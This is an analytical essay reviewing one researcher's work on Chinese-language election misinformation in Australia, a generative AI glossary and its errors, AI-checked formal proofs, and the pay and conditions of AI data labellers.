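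The strongest evidence that such an operation could happen on WeChat comes from Canada. During Canada's 2025 election, a government taskforce found that a popular WeChat account, Youli-Youmian, was at the centre of a coordinated and inauthentic operation to influence Chinese communities there. The same account had spread false narratives about the Conservative politician Michael Chong in 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025).

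Fordyce told the ABC that the RECapture team had found no evidence of a coordinated campaign to manipulate RedNote, apart from the effects of Chinese internet rules on what people may discuss. In July 2025 the Australian government's Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce reported that it had identified no interference, foreign or otherwise, that "compromised the delivery of the 2025 federal election". This supports the team's finding only in part, since an influence campaign could mislead some voters without compromising the delivery of an election.

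The two sides also use "foreign" differently. Hui reports from the team's data that many accounts spreading misleading claims about Australian politics were overseas, particularly in China. Yang replies that some belong to migration or education agencies, and that calling their posts foreign interference is an oversimplification. The taskforce reserves "foreign interference" for the actions of foreign governments and their proxies, so an agency in China that frightens migrants for money would not count. In 2026 AFP's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* described Facebook pages, run from Vietnam, that published false stories about Australian politicians. One Nation, a right-wing populist party, called them "a clear case of foreign interference", but AFP could not establish where the pages originally came from.

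The RECapture team cannot tell from its data who was behind most posts. It collects what a user can see, which excludes payments, private chats and instructions from a sponsor. RedNote also reveals so little about its accounts that Yang said it was impossible to tell whether one person or an organisation ran a given account. A government that wanted to influence voters could pay a migration agency to post the same material the agency already posts for profit. The team's findings therefore make a commercial explanation likely for many posts, but they are much weaker evidence that no state was involved.

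Marcus Reubenstein criticised the ABC story from the opposite direction in *Misinformation in politics*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Reubenstein objected that the story raised fears of foreign interference without evidence, relied on an unpublished RECapture report and did not show that the posts had influenced anyone. Reubenstein also doubted that many Chinese Australians believed Dutton spoke Mandarin. The objection about influence applies to the team's work too, as it did to the referendum study. Maley concludes that no false claim had a decisive or even substantial effect on the overall result.

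### The withdrawn misinformation bill

The federal government dropped its misinformation bill in November 2024 because it lacked support in the Senate. The bill would have let the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, monitor digital platforms and require them to keep records about misinformation. Yang told SBS News that neither the 2023 draft nor the later version included non-English sources or was aimed at services such as WeChat and RedNote. In its Lowy Institute article, the team made the narrower criticism that the draft did not explicitly address non-English material unless foreign interference was involved.

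A law about digital platforms can apply to Chinese posts without mentioning Chinese, so leaving out language does not necessarily make it ineffective. The team's stronger argument is practical. A regulator needs staff who can read the posts and companies that will provide data, and WeChat has little contact with Australian regulators. The bill also relied on tests of truth, intention and serious harm, so it would not have covered much of the team's material, which mixes facts with insinuation. The industry's voluntary code on misinformation leaves a similar gap. Maley lists Google, Facebook and TikTok among the companies that have adopted it, but not WeChat or RedNote.

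The free-speech objection is that a regulator should not decide which political claims people may hear. A platform that risks a penalty for leaving up a falsehood, but none for deleting a fair comment, will tend to delete both. Australia's constitution also implies a freedom of political communication, which limits what Parliament can restrict. The objection is stronger here because WeChat and RedNote already suppress political speech. On 24 March, four days after the ABC story, Dai found that RedNote searches for two hashtags meaning "Australian election" no longer returned recent posts. RedNote gave no explanation, but a company can easily deal with complaints about some posts on a topic by hiding the whole topic.

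The team acknowledges the conflict with free speech, and its own definitions show how hard the line is to draw. For the 2025 monitoring, it replaced the referendum study's broad approach with a search for deliberate misrepresentations of policy and manipulated political speech "intended to influence voter behaviour". This definition would be easier to use in a law, but it depends on intentions that the team usually cannot see. Read strictly, it would also exclude much of the commercial material that the team considers most important, since a migration agent who wants clients may not care how anyone votes.

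### Rules, education and audits

The referendum paper proposes that transparency requirements and laws on truth in political advertising should explicitly cover media in every language. Extending the transparency requirements would be fairly simple, because authorisation rules already exist and the AEC could hire people to check Chinese-language posts. But there is no federal law on truth in political advertising to extend. A government bill lapsed before the 2025 election, and independents have since introduced almost identical bills, according to Maley.

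Yang and her co-authors also want migrants to help design media education that explains how headlines earn money, how algorithms choose what people see and how ownership affects the news. Research co-authored by Yang found that over half of Chinese migrants did not know how Australia's political system works. Yang and Sukhmani Khorana of the University of New South Wales found that younger women often correct misleading posts for friends and family, and find the work emotionally tiring. The same stories return at every election, so Yang argues that public agencies could "prebunk" them by warning people before the stories spread. This avoids the free-speech problem, but it still needs a trial to show that it works.

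The most ambitious proposal is for technology companies to regularly audit their recommendation algorithms and publish how these affect the reach of political messages in different languages. Such audits could show what RECapture cannot, such as whether WeChat promotes angry videos. Australia's preference for technology-neutral rules may be an obstacle, according to the paper. Enforcement against a company based overseas would also be difficult.

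In October 2025 the team made four recommendations to the parliamentary inquiry into the election, and argued on the news site Crikey against treating disinformation merely as content. *Disinformation as a Vibe in Content Directed at Chinese-Australian Audiences* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a talk Heemsbergen and Yang gave at a communication conference that November. They argued that correcting facts has little effect because disinformation mainly spreads a general distrust of government and other authorities, and because people keep sharing claims they know to be false. They said this "vibe" is created through emotion, urgency and sweeping statements, with little logic or sourcing.

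The project had collected about 5,000 election items and identified some 280 disinformation posts and 941 disinformation advertisements. The advertisement figure is surprisingly high, since the team had counted only 645 party and independent advertisements on WeChat by April. Bruns was blogging live and may have recorded the total number of advertisements, or the figure may include commercial advertisements and other platforms. The term "vibe" also needs a clear definition, because emotion, urgency and sweeping claims are common in ordinary campaign advertising.

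The Strategist's *To fight disinformation, treat it as organised crime* (2025) also argues against focusing on content, but it proposes dismantling the networks behind disinformation by looking for coordinated fake accounts and financial patterns. This approach could work against agencies that profit from false visa stories, if investigators can get the account and payment records that RECapture lacks.

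The parliamentary inquiry covers interference "both foreign and domestic", according to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters' *Terms of Reference*. Laxale, the MP whose account RedNote had hidden, chairs the committee. Its interim report of June 2026 recommended that the government define and address "domestic interference" in electoral law, according to UMSU's *Election Conduct "Under Assault," Committee Finds*. This is close to the team's view that foreign governments are only part of the problem, but the committee was responding largely to aggressive campaigning at polling places. It also called for tougher authorisation laws and left generative AI for its final report, due in November 2026, according to The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026). Tougher authorisation laws would help with the advertisements RECapture found only if the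 AEC monitors WeChat and RedNote.

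## Generative AI and the people who label its data

Yang co-wrote a public glossary of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound in response to a user's instructions. *GenAI concepts* (Yang, Goldenfein and Nickels, 2024) explains 42 terms with examples and real cases. Yang wrote it with Nickels and Jake Goldenfein, a colleague at Melbourne Law School, for ADM+S and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's regulator for privacy and freedom of information. OVIC (2024) announced the launch on 9 May.

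*GenAI concepts* was meant for organisations thinking about using generative AI. Some were already trying services from the big technology companies, while others were ordering custom systems from smaller firms. Australia had no comprehensive AI law, so according to the publisher's description, an organisation that wanted to act responsibly and legally needed a deep understanding of the systems. In OVIC's launch statement, Goldenfein said the authors wanted to get past the "commercial hype" to questions about data flows, security and supply chains.

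The glossary has a technical, an operational and a regulatory part. A Victorian agency that wants a chatbot to answer public enquiries would need all three. Its staff can learn from the technical part that a large language model predicts likely next words, and so may answer the same question differently on different days. The operational part covers a system from its training data to its users. Here the agency is a "deployer" of a model that a separate "developer" trained, perhaps on personal information scraped from the web. The regulatory part explains the agency's duties, including ensuring that whatever it sends to the developer's model complies with Victorian privacy law.

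OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) still refers readers to the glossary for explanations of the basic concepts, but many of the glossary's examples are dated. GPT-4 is the newest OpenAI model it mentions, and its advice on spotting AI images by their hands and teeth is much less useful now that image generators draw both well. Yang and her co-authors also write that user feedback lets a model "continuously learn", which was misleading even in 2024 because the underlying model changes only when the developer trains it again, not during a conversation.

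### Two ways to define a frontier model

A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable of these. The glossary's entry on frontier models compares two kinds of definition, the first of which is based on risk. For example, staff from Google, OpenAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

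The second kind depends on how many basic arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report to the federal government. The EU AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Yang and colleagues put GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3.14 × 10^23. The European threshold is about 32 times that figure, and the American one about 318 times.

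The glossary makes two mistakes here that could confuse a reader who has to apply the rules. It defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of chip speed, but both thresholds count the total operations in training. It also presents high-impact capabilities and the 10^25 figure as two conditions a model must meet. Under the Act as passed in 2024, exceeding the figure creates a presumption that the model has such capabilities, and the developer can contest that presumption.

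A threshold based on computation is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. But a developer with better data or methods can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. A risk-based definition is closer to what regulators care about, but it requires someone to test the model, and the testers may miss a dangerous ability. Yang and colleagues observe that the definitions can coexist and may lead to different policies, but they do not choose between them.

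President Trump revoked the American executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. In Europe, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission could not fine the developers of these models until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

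The glossary's advice that developers who follow the relevant technical standards will probably comply with the AI Act has proved optimistic. The standards bodies missed two deadlines for high-risk systems and had published only one standard by October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

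### Prediction and verification in the news

In November 2025 Yang and Goldenfein wrote the 360info article *AI in journalism and democracy* with Daniel Angus, a professor of digital communication at the Queensland University of Technology. It explains how generative models work so that readers can judge their effect on the news.

Companies first collect text, images, video and sound from the internet, including journalism, academic work and chats. They also use collections of literature, and the authors say the access has not always been legal. Workers then clean, label and annotate the material for training, often for low wages in countries such as Kenya, India and China. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a vast number of values inside the model until its predictions are close enough to the expected results. When a user later asks for a short story on inflation figures, the model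 produces a sequence of word fragments that resembles the inflation stories in its training data.

This account places the labellers at slightly the wrong stage. When a language model learns to predict the next word of an existing text, nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answer. People matter more at a later stage, which the 2024 glossary covers under "reinforcement learning from human feedback". A person chooses the better of two answers, and the developer uses many such choices to adjust the model. Labelling is also central to systems that recognise objects, such as those in self-driving cars.

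The authors conclude from the way models predict text that "Prediction is not verification." A model fills a gap with something that sounds right, but predicting it doesn't involve checking whether it is right. The glossary gives an example from 2023, when two New York lawyers submitted a court brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT to check the cases, but its confirmation that they were real was just another prediction. A search of a legal database would have exposed the problem.

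The authors also make a stronger claim, that these systems "do not understand the world they depict or describe" and cannot grasp what "inflation" means. Whether this is true depends partly on what understanding is. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person in a closed room could follow rules for arranging Chinese characters and give perfect answers without understanding any Chinese. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of person and rules could understand Chinese, or that anything with the right abilities and internal organisation understands, whatever it is made of.

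The 360info article does not discuss this debate. It treats the fact that models learn by predicting text as evidence that they lack comprehension, but that fact does not show what they have learned. To predict articles about inflation well, a model might have to represent how prices, wages and interest rates affect one another. People would disagree about whether to call that understanding. Yang's own glossary states that an AI system does not "understand" anything, but also that tokens, the small units into which a model divides text, allow models to "understand".

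Editors and software engineers need to know whether AI output is correct and how anyone can tell. In some fields, AI systems now produce work that a machine can check completely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

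EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated each test's expected result as a mathematical property requiring the program to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof, and a small, trusted program inside the proof assistant Rocq checked it. Unlike a fuzz test, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input under the limit. The guarantees apply to 239 chosen starting points on a modelled computer, so the libraries may still have bugs elsewhere.

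The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had predicted this use of AI. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The method can handle very large proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude spent 11 days, largely on its own, writing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

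These results count against part of the 360info article. The article describes AI output as "simply a function of scale and training data", which is a poor description of a proof that passed a checker after many failed attempts. Telling users that the system behind such a proof cannot understand facts also seems uninformative. But the distinction between prediction and verification still holds, since the model predicts and a separate program verifies.

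A proof checker can only check formal statements, but people write news in ordinary language, and translating between the two is difficult even in mathematics. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI system can change an argument's meaning while turning it into formal code. The code may then be a valid proof even though the written argument is wrong. They show, for example, that the formal version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one.

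News raises a further problem because most of what a reporter has to establish lies outside any text. Software can compare an inflation figure with the official release, but it cannot prove that a witness saw what they describe or that a leaked document is authentic. Someone has to call the witness or find out where the document came from. A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources makes checking easier if someone opens those sources. The article's advice to journalists therefore holds regardless of its claim about comprehension, since even a reporter who understands inflation has to look up the figure.

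The paper's best argument about news is that a chatbot can write an article in seconds, while checking it takes about as long as it ever did, so more unchecked material is likely to circulate. The paper gives no figures on how often AI-written news is wrong or on how newsrooms use these tools, and its warning about public trust in institutions is a prediction.

They are also concerned about provenance (where information comes from) and object that AI content often circulates without clear labels. The EU has begun to address this through its AI Act. Most of the Act's rules took effect in August 2026, and on 2 December its transparency rule for generated content began to apply to some systems that were already on the market. Viewers can learn from a label how a video such as the AI-dubbed one of Peter Dutton was made, but not whether its claims are true.

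### Data workers in China and Australia

In 2026, Yang began interviewing the people who prepare data for AI systems. She had previously studied the hidden labour of the "little editors" who produce WeChat news. The 2024 glossary's entry on data labelling covered only the technique, not who does the work or how much they are paid. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), published in The Conversation on 24 August, reports what ten workers in China and Australia had told her so far.

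Most of her interviewees do general tasks, such as annotating audio or drawing boxes around objects in images for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines. They normally earn as little as A$6 a day, or even less, and the long hours give them eye strain and back pain. Workers with a PhD or equivalent qualification, especially those in rich countries, can get specialised tasks that pay A$400 to A$800 an hour. One hour at A$400 equals about 67 days at A$6, but the gap in yearly income is probably smaller because specialised tasks are rare and a worker may get only a few hours of them.

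The workers have no formal contracts. The platforms classify them as "users" and call on them when a suitable task comes up. The user agreements mainly protect the companies, for example by forbidding workers from disclosing what they see. Workers often do not know which company they are labelling data for, or whether a person or an AI agent judges their work, and they have little right of appeal.

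US platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task. Chinese platforms and companies often pay only after checking the work against a preset standard, so a worker whose labels fail may go unpaid for hours of work. The US platforms also pay better, but they are closed to workers in China. Those workers could disguise their location with a VPN, but they would risk losing their accounts.

Companies want experienced workers because they work faster and new workers need training, but low pay drives people away. Yang reports that some companies have responded by recruiting people with fewer alternatives, including through local government programmes that support disabled people. These recruits are less likely to leave because the job is often their last resort. A job they can do from home may still be valuable to people other employers have turned away. Yang objects that companies benefit from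 these workers' lack of alternatives and can keep them without raising their pay.

All ten interviewees said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. They did not seem very worried about losing the work, which Yang attributes to pessimism. One said that somebody else would take the money if they did not, and that AI would replace them eventually anyway.

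Yang's ten interviews can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is. In her article, she does not say how many of the ten live in each country or how she found them. The interviewees are also poorly placed to know why work is becoming scarce. AI may be taking over the easy tasks, but platforms could also be recruiting more workers or sending tasks to countries with lower wages. Yang describes the fieldwork as ongoing.

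A survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO) found that many online crowdworkers had degrees, often in science or technology, but mostly did routine data work, according to eTrade for all's *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*. This fits Yang's account of educated young people who cannot find better jobs. The ILO's 2017 survey covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries. They averaged US$4.43 per paid hour, or US$3.31 after counting unpaid time, such as looking for tasks. A wage of A$6 for an eight-hour day is 75 Australian cents an hour, far below the ILO average, so Yang's lowest figures probably describe the bottom of the market. However, the ILO surveyed English-language platforms, and pay on Chinese ones may well be lower.

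*Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, also finds that companies depend on data workers in poorer countries and systematically undervalue their labour. Rich countries have similar problems. CWA, an American communications union, describes long chains of subcontractors between US data workers and the technology companies that use their work. Such subcontracting helps to explain why Yang's interviewees could not name their clients.

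The content itself is a danger to other workers, one that Yang's article barely mentions. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP (2025) about spending whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies, with no mental health support. Kanyugi is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, an 800-member group in Nairobi that was preparing a code of conduct for the major platforms.

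### AI risks and public accountability

In these three works, Yang and her co-authors write mostly about harms that have already begun, including badly paid labour, data that companies took without permission, and text that nobody has verified. The glossary also covers environmental harm, citing an estimate that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres could evaporate 700,000 litres of fresh water. Much of this is a problem of public accountability, since outsiders cannot easily find out where a system's data came from or who prepared it.

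The glossary defines AI safety broadly, as making sure that people develop and use AI in line with the values of "the broader public or specific user groups". The two can conflict, since a political campaign is a user group and may want an advertisement that the wider public would consider misleading. These works do not appear to include any statement by Yang on loss of control, or on alignment in the technical sense of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

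Yang and her co-authors are cautious about technical fixes. Guardrails, the rules and filters that developers put around a model, have limited effect because users can get around most of them. The glossary recommends human oversight, but warns that giving a person the final decision is often not the best form of oversight and may be impossible. It also describes audits of the technology and the company behind it. Yang's election research led her to make a similar proposal for social media recommendation algorithms.

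In her August article, Yang calls for protections and a long-term plan for data workers, but does not name a law or specify the protections. Her findings suggest some, such as pay for time spent on rejected tasks and a right to appeal to a person. If an AI agent rejects a worker's labels and the worker loses the pay, the platform is using automated decision-making, which ADM+S was set up to study. The EU AI Act already classes software that evaluates workers as high-risk, and its rules for such systems will apply from December 2027. Those rules will not help labellers in China who work for Chinese platforms, and the labellers Yang interviewed in Australia would need Australian rules.
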